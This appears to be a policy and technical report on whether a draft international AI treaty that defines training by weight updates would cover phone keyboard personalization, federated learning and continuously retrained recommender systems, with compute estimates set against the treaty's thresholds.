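# Exempting on-device personalization and federated learning from a treaty that defines AI training by weight updates

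## What a weight-update definition of training covers

Researchers and advocacy groups have drafted several international treaties that would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. None is in force. Such a treaty must define training, and one natural test is whether a process changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Companies change weights when they build a chatbot. But a phone keyboard may also change weights as it adapts to its owner's vocabulary, and many recommender systems (software that picks videos or products for each user) and business forecasting tools do so every day.

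Phones update model weights in two main ways. On-device personalization adjusts a model on one user's device with that user's data and keeps the result there. Federated learning trains one shared model on data from many devices or organizations without letting the coordinator read each participant's data. Read literally, a weight-update definition covers both. The definition is overbroad, meaning that it covers activity the rule's purpose gives no reason to regulate, such as training autocorrect under treaties aimed at dangerous AI. Drafters can narrow the definition, or keep it wide and exempt small amounts of computing, small models, or certain devices or purposes.

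### Weights, gradients and the cost of training

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in text or images as numbers, multiplies them by its weights (also called parameters) and adds up the results, layer after layer, to produce its output as numbers. In a language model, the output is a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A small keyboard model might have a million weights, while the largest chatbots have hundreds of billions or more.

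Training improves the weights step by step. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer and calculates one number, the loss, that measures the error. It then works backwards through the network to find how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The list of these slopes, one per weight, is the gradient. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

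new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

A large developer repeats this on trillions of tokens and a phone on perhaps a few thousand, but the operation is the same.

Developers usually train in stages. Pre-training sets the initial weights using a very large body of general data. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset chosen for a task, company or person. To save memory, a developer can leave the original weights fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added weights that is often less than 1 percent of the model's size. The device then runs the model and adapter together. Rewriting the prompt, the text given to the model, can also change the output considerably, but it doesn't change any weights.

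Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the count of arithmetic steps. For most language models a rule of thumb gives a fair estimate:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about four, because the computer calculates gradients for the weights and gradients for the intermediate results, which it passes back to earlier layers. With an adapter, the total is closer to 4ND because the fixed weights don't need gradients of their own.

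Training a keyboard model with 1 million weights once on 10,000 tokens of its owner's typing takes 6 × 1,000,000 × 10,000, or 6 × 10¹⁰, FLOP. A recent phone can perform that many operations in seconds.

### A keyboard under the draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted a possible treaty on AI training, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The definitions in Article II fairly easily cover a phone keyboard, although the treaty's aim has nothing to do with one.

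Article II(1) covers any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action, and expressly includes systems that "can learn from experience and improve performance." A personalized keyboard would be hard to exclude because its selling point is that it improves with experience, even if its manufacturer contested whether guessing the next word requires cognition.

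Article II(5) defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search and learning methods. The weekly update on the phone fits this definition. It is a computational process that uses a gradient-based method to adjust parameters, and each step lowers the loss. Scher and colleagues define parameters as the specifications of how information propagates through a neural network, such as weights and biases. The paragraph also lists fine-tuning among the methods. The text sets no minimum duration or number of weights, and it doesn't mention who owns the machine or why it is running.

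Article II(7) classifies this training run as post-training, which it defines as any run after a model's pre-training. The definition also includes all training on an AI that existed before the agreement entered into force. Every keyboard model already on a phone at that date would therefore undergo post-training each time it adapted, however its maker had first built it.

Training an adapter still meets the definition, because the adapter's weights help to specify how information moves through the network and Article II(5) does not require the original weights to change. The definition probably does not cover a keyboard that only adds a surname to a stored word list, or an assistant that saves its user's preferences as text and puts them into the prompt, because neither optimizes parameters in the drafters' sense. Article II(19), a definition used in the draft's restrictions on research,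 also excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, and gives prompting as the example. The definition of training could therefore cover one of two products that feel identical to the user and not the other.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines a training run the same way, so the wording is not a slip in the latest version. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) instead leaves training undefined and bases its duties on the computing required to develop an AI system. The drafter then does not have to rule on each weight update, but an inspector would still have to decide which updates belong to a system's development. Miotti's definition of AI is also at least as wide as the weight-update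 definition, since one of its six branches covers any set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task.

### Which training triggers a duty

Scher and colleagues separate the question of whether a process counts as training from the question of whether anyone owes a duty because of it. Article II defines training without regard to size, and Article IV imposes duties based on size alone, subject to special permissions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The thresholds are somewhat below the scale of near-frontier models of mid-2025.

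| Size of the run | First training of a new model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight or approval | No oversight or approval |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Report and approval | Report and approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report and approval | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Before a training run in the middle band starts, the government concerned must report it to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would administer the agreement. The report must include all training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors representing the United States and China must be physically present at the training facility and approve the run in writing, and either side may refuse. The developer may use only techniques on a list that the agency keeps. During the run, the agency may ask for copies of the model, and it may order a pause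 if monitoring detects worrying capabilities.

Under the earlier text, the developer had the agency's approval if the agency did not respond or ask for more time within 30 days. The later version keeps the same definition of training, but accidentally exceeding 10²² FLOP under it has considerably worse consequences for the developer.

The lower cap on post-training is unusual. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set computing thresholds, and only the draft by Scher and colleagues has a separate ban for post-training. The drafters explain in their notes that the ban is meant for powerful models that already exist, but Article IV applies it to every post-training run.

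The phone in the keyboard example is training a model under the draft's definition, but its owner does not have to report it. The keyboard's update of 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP is about 170 billion times smaller than the smallest run that triggers a duty. Even if inspectors added every update together, one phone repeating the update every week would need some three billion years to reach the threshold. A company that coordinates updates on a billion phones might have duties, depending on the counting rule, which determines which updates inspectors add together before they compare the total with the threshold.

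The exemption by quantity does not extend to research, which Article VIII restricts regardless of size. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, includes distributed or decentralized training among the restricted areas. The version on the book's website adds training methods "optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware," which nearly describes the work of federated learning engineers. MIRI points out that the article explicitly permits research that neither advances general capabilities toward superintelligence nor undermines verification, and it also permits narrow applications, so a keyboard team would have a decent defence. But that defence would depend on how an official interpreted the team's purpose, while the phone's owner can rely on a numerical threshold.

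### Why the drafters want breadth

Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI is "possibly too broad." They would like to refine it so that it clearly excludes obviously safe systems, such as spellcheck and image recognition. Predictive keyboards are similar to spellcheck, so the concession more or less covers them too. The definition may be broad partly because they adapted it from a United States bill to protect AI whistleblowers. A loose definition does more harm in a treaty that bans activities than in a whistleblower law, where it protects a few more people who report wrongdoing.

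The drafters keep the definition broad anyway, because developers could work around a narrow one. If a treaty banned only machine learning, researchers might race ahead with another way of building AI that did not technically meet the definition. The drafters also regard superintelligence as a moving target, so a text tailored to today's large language models would fit their successors badly. Article II(5) includes the phrase "other search/learning methods" for the same reason.

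A similar argument applies to the stages of training. If a treaty counted only pre-training, a developer could pre-train a modest model within the limit and use the rest of its computing power for what it called fine-tuning. Scher and colleagues worry in particular about future inventions that make much better use of fine-tuning, which they think could arrive with little warning. A treaty also has to deal with existing models. As of mid-2025, they count between 50 and 100 models trained above 10²⁴ FLOP, many with weights that anyone can download. A treaty can't recall weights that have already been released, but it can try to stop people from modifying them heavily, which requires counting further training as training.

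Current regulation gives some support to this worry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review that discusses European, American and British rules, reports that no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking that developers have not got around computing thresholds through fine-tuning, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) or training spread across reporting boundaries. A broad definition does not provide that check, but it does remove the defence that the activity was not training.

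The argument gives a good reason to cover many training methods, but a much weaker reason to cover training runs of every size, because a developer looking for a loophole gains little from an exemption for runs of sixty billion operations. The definition covers the keyboard only as a by-product of wording that the drafters chose for other reasons, and they rely on the threshold to exempt it.

### What overbreadth costs

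As long as the threshold stays at 10²² FLOP, individual phone owners are unaffected. MIRI describes the thresholds as designed to exclude "most household and personal use." But a threshold is easier to change than a definition. Under Article III, the agency's Director-General may change the FLOP limits immediately if inaction poses a security risk, but after thirty days the change needs the consent of both the United States and China. The drafters also expect pressure to lower the limits. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, and they warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued, which is one of their reasons for restricting research. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say that doing so would not be morally desirable. If the limits fell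 far enough, the exemption for personal use would no longer apply, and nothing else would keep inspectors out of private devices.

For companies, the more immediate problem is the reporting duties, which fit federated learning badly. Article IV lets the agency refuse a run if its staff cannot get sufficient access to the training data, but federated systems are designed so that the company has no readable copy to show them. The article is also written for a training facility that inspectors can visit, whereas much of federated training takes place on users' phones. A firm whose combined updates crossed 10²² FLOP might therefore be unable to comply even if it wanted to, and the consequences go beyond a fine. Under Article II(2), AI development that breaks the limits without authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence." A government seems very unlikely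 to apply that sentence to a phone keyboard, but the manufacturer's lawyers would still have to consider the risk.

Inspectors' time is limited too. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that as a threshold falls, more actors become able to breach the agreement and enforcement becomes more expensive. Their analysis concerns thresholds, not definitions, and excludes consumer processors. But the same problem arises with any rule that requires approval for more harmless runs, because reviewing each one takes time that inspectors could spend examining a data center.

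The definition also affects political support for the treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines a cap on training computation much like the one in the draft. Finke notes that polls suggest limits on AI development could win public backing in the United States and Britain, though there is little data for most other countries. Finke also argues that a state becomes more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty, and that a smaller loss of sovereignty is enough when no signatory can switch off another's chips. This argument mainly concerns a state's freedom to leave, but it probably also applies to foreign inspectors reviewing consumer software. A government can defend inspections of a few very large data centers to its public more easily than inspections of what people type.

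### Where the proposals stand

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt it immediately, and its summary outlines a gradual path. Governments would first make joint commitments and track AI hardware domestically, then set up secure channels between senior officials and give advance notice of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits.

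The United States and China have since taken a step resembling part of this path. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on AI, with a meeting due by November. They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

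Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that they agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this commitment. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

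None of the reported terms limits or defines the training of AI models. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. At home, his administration has preferred an agreement with the companies. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that the signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor to assess the safety of their models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

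## How phones update weights: personalization and federated learning

Current phones run language models with billions of weights but rarely train them. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, point out that the models built into iOS and Android have identical weights for every user. If an assistant seems to know the phone's owner, software has probably found some of the owner's records and put them into the prompt, which doesn't count as training under the draft agreement. Adjusting a large language model's weights on the phone works in experiments but is still mostly confined to research.

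Federated learning has a longer commercial history, especially in Google's keyboard, Gboard. The keyboard already had over 1 billion installs when Google's engineers described federated training for Gboard's search suggestions in *Applied Federated Learning* (2018).

### Personalization on one phone

Geyko and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on an iPhone 17 Pro. Their main task was to predict a person's star rating of a product from that person's earlier reviews in a public benchmark. The app turns each stored review into a training example, with the text as the question and the star rating as the right answer. For each example, the phone calculates the gradient and adjusts an adapter, while the original weights stay fixed. After three passes over the reviews, the app saves the adapter, which takes up a few megabytes, and loads it with the model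 for each prediction. Neither the reviews nor the adapter has to leave the phone.

The phone doesn't do all of the training, however. The model first has to learn the task from many people's examples, which no single phone has. Geyko and colleagues therefore trained a separate adapter on a server and merged it into the model before the phone began training. A company selling a personalized assistant would probably do the same. The draft agreement counts both stages as training, although only the second takes place on the user's device.

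Memory is the tightest limit. Ordinary fine-tuning stores three extra numbers for every weight it changes, and the intermediate results from each layer. Training only an adapter avoids most of the extra numbers. Geyko and colleagues also stored each fixed weight in 4 bits instead of 16, a technique called quantization, and recalculated intermediate results instead of keeping them in memory. Memory use peaked at 4.1 gigabytes with examples of 1,024 tokens. The phone has 12 gigabytes, but iOS shuts down any app that uses more than about 6. A model with 8 billion parameters stayed within that limit only for examples of up to 256 tokens, and almost all of the reviews were longer.

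One person's 405 reviews came to 640,000 training tokens over the three passes. The run took 1.74 hours and used 47 percent of a battery charge. Training on a history of 987 reviews drained a full battery before it finished, and took more than seven hours with the phone plugged in. On a movie-tagging task with a median of 36 records per person, the median run took only 3 minutes. In the long runs, the phone slowed to about half its initial speed as it heated up. The app also had to stay open with the screen on, because iOS cut off its access to the graphics processor within seconds of the user leaving it.

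Training an adapter normally takes about 4ND operations, but recalculating the intermediate results adds another forward pass, for a total of about 6ND. The 405-review run therefore used about 6 × 3 billion × 640,000, or 1.2 × 10¹⁶, FLOP. The draft agreement first requires a report at 10²² FLOP, about 870,000 times as much. Training continuously at its sustained speed of 83 to 89 tokens a second, the phone would take about 200 years to reach that threshold.

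It is less clear how many people would benefit. In the movie-tagging test, adapters trained on the phone raised accuracy from 36.6 to 48.6 percent, almost exactly as much as server-trained adapters did. When Geyko and colleagues trained each person's adapter on someone else's history, most of the improvement disappeared, so the adapters had learned something about the individual. But the test used people with unusually long histories, and even among them the gain was uneven. The eight people with 100 or more records gained 17 points on average, while groups with shorter histories gained between 0 and 4. On news categories and headlines, server-trained adapters improved the scores by less than one point. A manufacturer could reasonably decide that putting a few old records into the prompt is good enough.

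The software isn't ready either. MLX, Apple's framework for running and training models, contained fast code for the backward pass, but no program called it and it gave wrong results. Geyko and colleagues repaired it, which made training 1.47 times faster. In August 2026 they examined ten other runtimes, the programs that execute models on a device, and found equivalent code in only one. Apple's Core ML and Google's LiteRT support training only on floating-point weights, which take much more memory than 4-bit ones. Better software could remove these obstacles on phones people already own, so drafters shouldn't assume that large models on phones will keep fixed weights for long.

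Researchers have also fine-tuned smaller models on a range of ordinary phones. *MobileFineTuner* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces open-source tools that can train either an adapter or all of a model's weights. When memory runs short, the software moves weights it isn't using to the phone's storage. The researchers used it to build a campus health assistant that learns from its user's sleep, heart rate and screen time.

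Geng and colleagues also reviewed 13 earlier methods for fine-tuning language models on private data. Only two had run on phones. The other 11 had run in simulations or on developer boards or PCs. One of the two, XPerT, sent the user's data to a server for preparation and left only the final weight updates to the phone. A treaty that exempted on-device training would have to specify whether a system like XPerT qualifies.

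### One round of federated averaging

The usual method of federated learning is federated averaging. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, describe how Google runs it on Android phones, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe a later version with stronger privacy protection. A server coordinates the training in rounds. In the later version, one round works like this:

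1. Phones that are idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi tell the server that they are available. The server selects some of them and tells the others when to check in again.
2. The server sends each selected phone the current weights of the shared model, along with instructions for training it.
3. Each phone trains the model on text stored on the phone and subtracts the old weights from the new ones. The difference is the phone's update. If the owner unplugs the phone or starts using it, training stops.
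4. The phone clips its update, which means scaling it down if it exceeds a fixed size, and sends it to the server.
5. The server adds up the updates, adds random noise to the total and divides by the number of phones. It uses the result to change the shared model, and the next round begins.

In simplified form, the server calculates:

new shared weights = old shared weights + step size × (sum of clipped updates + noise) ÷ number of phones

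This calculation is the merging step, which combines many people's updates into one shared model. A million phones that personalize their keyboards separately produce a million slightly different models, each trained on one person's text, while a million phones in federated learning produce one model trained on text from all of them. The training on each phone may look the same either way, so inspecting phones one by one would miss the difference, but the company running the server knows about every round.

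Bonawitz and colleagues found that between 6 and 10 percent of phones dropped out of a typical training round, so the server initially selected 130 percent of the number it needed and ignored any that reported late. Phones whose updates never reached the shared model still performed training computations under the draft's definition.

After the final round, engineers test the model and send it to users' phones, including phones that took no part in training. The phones then use the model to make suggestions and don't need to train it again until the company starts another run.

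### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Google's server doesn't receive the text on a phone, but an update can still reveal some of it. A European Union (2025) briefing, *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, warns that an attacker who analyzes the updates may be able to infer sensitive information, such as whether a particular record was in the training data. Google uses two techniques to reduce this risk.

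Secure aggregation prevents the server from reading any individual update. Suppose Ana's phone has an update that raises one weight by 3, and Ben's has one that raises it by 5. The phones first agree on a secret random number, say 40. Ana's phone adds it and sends 43, while Ben's phone subtracts it and sends −35. Neither number reveals anything by itself, but the server can add them to get 8, the correct total. The full protocol masks every weight this way across a large group of phones, and the server can still recover the total if some phones lose their connection partway through.

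The guarantee holds only if the server follows the protocol. The server's workload grows with the square of the number of phones, which in 2019 limited each group to a few hundred. Google therefore ran the protocol separately in several groups and added the groups' totals in the ordinary way. The server could see each group's total but not the update from any one phone.

Even with secure aggregation, the finished model can reveal what someone typed. A keyboard might memorize one person's address and suggest it to a stranger. Differential privacy limits this risk. A training process is differentially private if its possible results are almost equally likely whether or not any one person took part. Clipping each phone's update limits how much that phone can change the shared model, and adding random noise hides most of the influence that remains.

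For their British English model, Xu and colleagues clipped updates to a size of 5, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. An update of size 20 would shrink to a quarter of that. The noise in the total had a standard deviation of 35 for each weight, or seven times the limit. Divided among 6,500 phones, this is about 0.005. The privacy guarantee weakens when the same phone takes part repeatedly, so Google also made phones wait between two and six days before rejoining.

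Protecting privacy considerably increases the computing needed for training. Bonawitz and colleagues found that a few hundred phones per round were enough for most models to learn efficiently. Xu and colleagues compared runs that used 500 phones and little noise with runs that used 6,500 phones and 13 times as much noise, which protects privacy more strongly. The models performed about equally well, but the runs with more noise took roughly 13 times as much computing. A treaty that counts FLOP would count all of this extra computing, even though it is done to protect the phones' owners.

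### Phones and organizations

Google's system uses cross-device federated learning, in which the participants are many personal devices, each with a small amount of its user's data. In cross-silo federated learning, the participants are a few organizations, such as banks or hospitals, each with a lot of data. The European Union briefing gives the example of a brain tumour project in which no single location had enough suitable data to train an AI system, so the participants trained one together without moving their records to a central store.

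The method is the same, but a hospital can train on a server that runs all day, while a phone can contribute only when its owner doesn't need it. Hospitals and banks can also train much larger models. The definition of federated learning doesn't limit the size of the model or the type of chip, so an exemption for "federated learning" would cover companies linking their data centers as well as a phone keyboard.

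The briefing also describes federated learning without a central server, in which participants send their model parameters directly to each other. If a treaty placed its duties on the coordinating company, there would be no obvious party to hold responsible for such a system.

### Google's keyboard

Xu and colleagues trained more than twenty language models for Gboard by 2023, each for a particular language and country. Some suggest the next word, while others re-rank candidate words as a person types. The models had 2.4 million, 4.4 million or 6.4 million parameters, for vocabularies of about 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 words respectively. At least 6,500 phones contributed to each successful training round. Those phones came from populations that Xu and colleagues estimated at 0.8 million devices (Portuguese in Portugal) to 16.6 million (Portuguese in Brazil).

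Next-word models took between 530 and 3,600 rounds to train. The re-ranking models, which had the largest vocabulary, took between 430 and 1,360. No phone contributed to any of these models more than eight times. Only two models used secure aggregation, which made training noticeably slower.

The practical benefits were modest. With the re-ranking models, people corrected their words 0.7 to 2 percent less often. In five European countries, the new next-word models were clearly more accurate than the simpler statistical models they replaced. In the United States, where Google already used a neural network, accuracy changed little.

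In June 2023, Google launched its first keyboard language model to combine secure aggregation with the strongest form of differential privacy it used, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023). It also began to require differential privacy for all new federated training of the keyboard's language models. Zhang and colleagues suggested that phones might one day send raw data to a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Google has since moved in this direction with a 2026 system that shifts training from phones to servers.

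The models have also become somewhat larger. *Efficient Language Model Architectures for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Ro, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2024) tested models with 9 million and 11 million parameters on users' phones, with 500 phones in each round. These models started from random weights, so the draft agreement would count their training on the phones as pre-training. The models in the 2023 deployment were trained on public web text before they reached the phones, so their federated training would count as post-training, which has a lower cap.

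Ro and colleagues also redesigned the kind of model that Google had used in 2023. After 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones each, the new version predicted the next word correctly 17.5 percent of the time, compared with 17.3 percent for the old design. Both figures exclude words outside the model's vocabulary. Even after Google trained them on millions of people's phones, these models fell far short of the systems that worry the treaty's drafters.

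### How much computing the keyboard uses

The rule of thumb from the previous section gives a rough figure for a whole federated run. Take the largest model from 2023, with 6.4 million parameters, and train it for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each. Assume that each phone trains on 1,000 words per round. These models treat a whole word as one token, so the total is:

6 × 6,400,000 × 1,000 × 6,500 × 3,000 ≈ 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

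This is about 13,000 times less than 10²² FLOP. A single phone contributes about 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP in a round, slightly less than the weekly update of the personalized keyboard in the earlier example. The example is realistic because Ro and colleagues ran almost the same combination of model size, phones and rounds. The number of rounds is high for this model, though, since the 6.4-million-parameter models in the 2023 deployment took at most 1,360 rounds.

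The 1,000 words are an assumption, but figures from two of Google's runs provide an upper estimate. Bonawitz and colleagues report that Google's keyboard team trained an earlier model on 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users, or about 400 sentences per user. Ro and colleagues cut off each text sequence at ten words. If both figures apply, a phone trains on at most 4,000 words in a round, and the total rises to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, still about 3,300 times below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because people often type fewer than ten words at a time on a phone.

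The 6ND rule also overstates the work for models this small, because a large share of their weights is in the input embedding table, which requires almost no arithmetic. The table has a row of 96 numbers for each of about 30,000 words, and for each input word the model looks up only that word's row. Excluding the table, which holds about 2.9 million of the 6.4 million weights, lowers the first estimate from 7.5 × 10¹⁷ to about 4.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The output table is the same size but still counts, because the model uses every row to score the possible next words.

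Both estimates omit the phones that drop out, which could add as much as 30 percent, and Google's earlier pre-training on public text. To count the pre-training, an inspector would need Google's records.

| Training run | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Times below 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One iPhone, 405 reviews (Geyko and colleagues) | 3 billion | 0.64 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 870,000 |
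| One iPhone, 987 reviews (Geyko and colleagues) | 3 billion | 2.35 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ | 240,000 |
| Federated keyboard, 1,000 words per phone (assumed) | 6.4 million | 19.5 billion | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 13,000 |
| Federated keyboard, 11-million-parameter test, at most (Ro and colleagues) | 11 million | 36 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 4,200 |
| Federated keyboard, 4,000 words per phone (upper estimate) | 6.4 million | 78 billion | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ | 3,300 |

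The figure for the 11-million-parameter test is also a maximum, because it assumes that every phone used its full allowance of 24,000 tokens per round. Few people type enough to reach that limit.

The federated run combines nearly 20 million contributions from phones, but on the 1,000-word assumption it uses only about 65 times as much computing as one iPhone learning from 405 reviews. The iPhone's model is almost 500 times larger, which offsets most of the difference in data. If Google trained an adapter for a 3-billion-parameter model with the same number of phones, rounds and tokens, the total would be about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the threshold would be only 28 times higher. With 4,000 tokens per phone, the threshold would be 7 times higher.

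At the speed Geyko and colleagues measured, each phone would need 11 to 45 seconds of training per round. Google's published keyboard runs are far smaller than this, and iOS would not currently let an iPhone do the work in the background. But the keyboard runs are so much smaller mainly because their model is tiny, and the gap would shrink quickly if companies used the same method to train the language models already on people's phones.

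## Recommender systems and business tools that retrain continuously

Federated keyboard training uses thousands of times less computing than the draft agreement's reporting threshold, but some other routine weight updates use much more. Meta has trained a recommender that uses about as much computing in a year as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, updates all the weights of its main coding model as often as every five hours. An exemption for "routine" or "continuous" training would cover all three.

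### How clicks change a recommender's weights

Whenever someone opens a video app, it picks a handful of videos from millions. A retrieval model first narrows the choice to a few thousand videos, and a ranking model then estimates how likely the person is to click on, like or finish each one. Advertising works in much the same way. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes systems that must retrieve and rank thousands of ads within milliseconds.

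Most of a ranking model's weights are in its embedding tables, which have one row of numbers for each user, video or creator. A neural network on top takes the rows for one user and one video and calculates the probabilities. Suppose Ana watches a video about baking bread to the end. Training adjusts her row, the video's row and the network's weights so that the predicted probability of her finishing it would have been higher. After enough clicks, people with similar tastes have similar rows, even though no one has given the system any information about what bread is.

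*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, continuously retrains its recommender system. The system first trains once on stored records of past behaviour. After release, it enters an online training stage with no planned end. One stream of data records what users do, and another records the information behind each recommendation. A program matches the two to produce training examples. Some matches take days, because a person may see a product on Monday and buy it on Thursday. Training servers use the examples to adjust the weights, then send the new weights to the servers that make recommendations.

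ByteDance's models usually took up several terabytes, too much to copy every few minutes, so the system sent only the rows that had changed since the last transfer. If 100,000 rows change in a minute and each contains 1,024 numbers, the transfer is about 400 megabytes. The network's own weights change more slowly, so ByteDance copied them once a day, when few people were using the service.

Frequent updates help because people's interests shift quickly. Liu and colleagues tested this on a public dataset of ad clicks, measuring how often a model scored a clicked ad above an ignored one. The figure was about 79.4 percent without online training, 79.66 percent with updates every five hours, and 79.80 percent with updates every half hour. Online training improved the same measure much more in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, by 14 to 18 percent on each of seven days. A treaty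 that stopped these updates would probably cost an advertising business money within days.

Both stages count as training under the draft agreement. The online stage would probably be post-training, which has the lower cap of 10²³ FLOP, but a recommender's initial training isn't neatly separate from later changes. ByteDance's system adds rows as new users and videos appear, and deletes rows that have been inactive for long enough.

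### Recommenders at the scale of language models

Older recommenders had enormous tables but did relatively little arithmetic on each example. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao et al., 2024) describes a different design at Meta. It treats a person's history as a sequence of tokens, each a video or an action such as a like or a skip. A network resembling a language model learns to predict what the person will do next. The new models have up to 1.5 trillion parameters, and Meta has used them on a platform with billions of users. In live tests, the main measure of engagement rose by 12.4 percent.

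These models kept improving as computing increased a thousandfold, while the older design stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters. Data is also unlikely to run out. In their conference slides, Zhai and colleagues estimate that recommender systems generate between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens a day, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 15 trillion in total. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep making recommenders larger, much as they do with chatbots.

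As with the keyboard models, applying the 6ND rule to every parameter would overstate the computing. Zhai and colleagues instead report that a year of training their largest model takes close to the total computing used for GPT-3 or Llama 2. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Spread over a year, this is about 8.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day. If inspectors added the days together, the recommender would pass the reporting threshold after 12 days and the post-training cap after about four months. The comparison comes from a chart with a logarithmic scale, so the true figure could easily be two or three times higher or lower.

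Meta's advertising models have since become much larger. Meta (2025) introduced the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), which it uses to improve its other advertising models. According to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026), GEM has trillions of parameters in its embedding tables and billions in its network. Meta trains it on several thousand of the latest graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training, and reaches 20 to 25 percent of their theoretical speed. Meta quadrupled the training FLOP in 12 months. At that pace, a run of 10²³ FLOP would grow to 10²⁴ in about 20 months.

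Meta didn't publish the total, but a cautious estimate is possible. Assume 3,000 GPUs running at 20 percent of their theoretical speed, and count each as one H100-equivalent, the draft agreement's unit of computing capacity. One unit equals an NVIDIA H100 chip performing 990 trillion operations a second. A day of training then takes:

3,000 × 990 trillion × 0.2 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 5.1 × 10²² FLOP

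A cluster of this size would cross the reporting threshold in less than five hours and the 10²⁴ cap in about 20 days. Its actual daily compute is probably higher, because the latest GPUs are considerably faster than an H100. Meta hasn't said how many days a run lasts.

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, gives 6ND estimates of training compute for several open language models, including SmolLM3-3B, which Geyko and colleagues fine-tuned on an iPhone.

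| Training | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Federated keyboard, whole run (upper estimate) | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Meta's 2024 recommender, one day | 8.6 × 10²⁰ |
| **Draft agreement: report and approval** | **10²²** |
| GEM, one day (estimate) | 5.1 × 10²² |
| Llama-3.2-1B, pre-training | 5.4 × 10²² |
| **Draft agreement: post-training prohibited** | **10²³** |
| SmolLM3-3B, pre-training | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| Meta's 2024 recommender, one year | 3.2 × 10²³ |
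| **Draft agreement: all training prohibited** | **10²⁴** |
| Qwen3-8B, pre-training | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

Updates may soon become more frequent too. Meta (2026) also described its Adaptive Ranking Model, which has about 1 trillion parameters and has chosen ads on Instagram since late 2025. Among the people targeted, it raised ad conversions, such as purchases, by 3 percent and the share of ads clicked by 5 percent. Meta plans to make small, constant updates to the weights in place. A rule that requires approval before each training run would be hard to apply to such a system, because the run would have no obvious beginning.

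### Customer adapters and training between institutions

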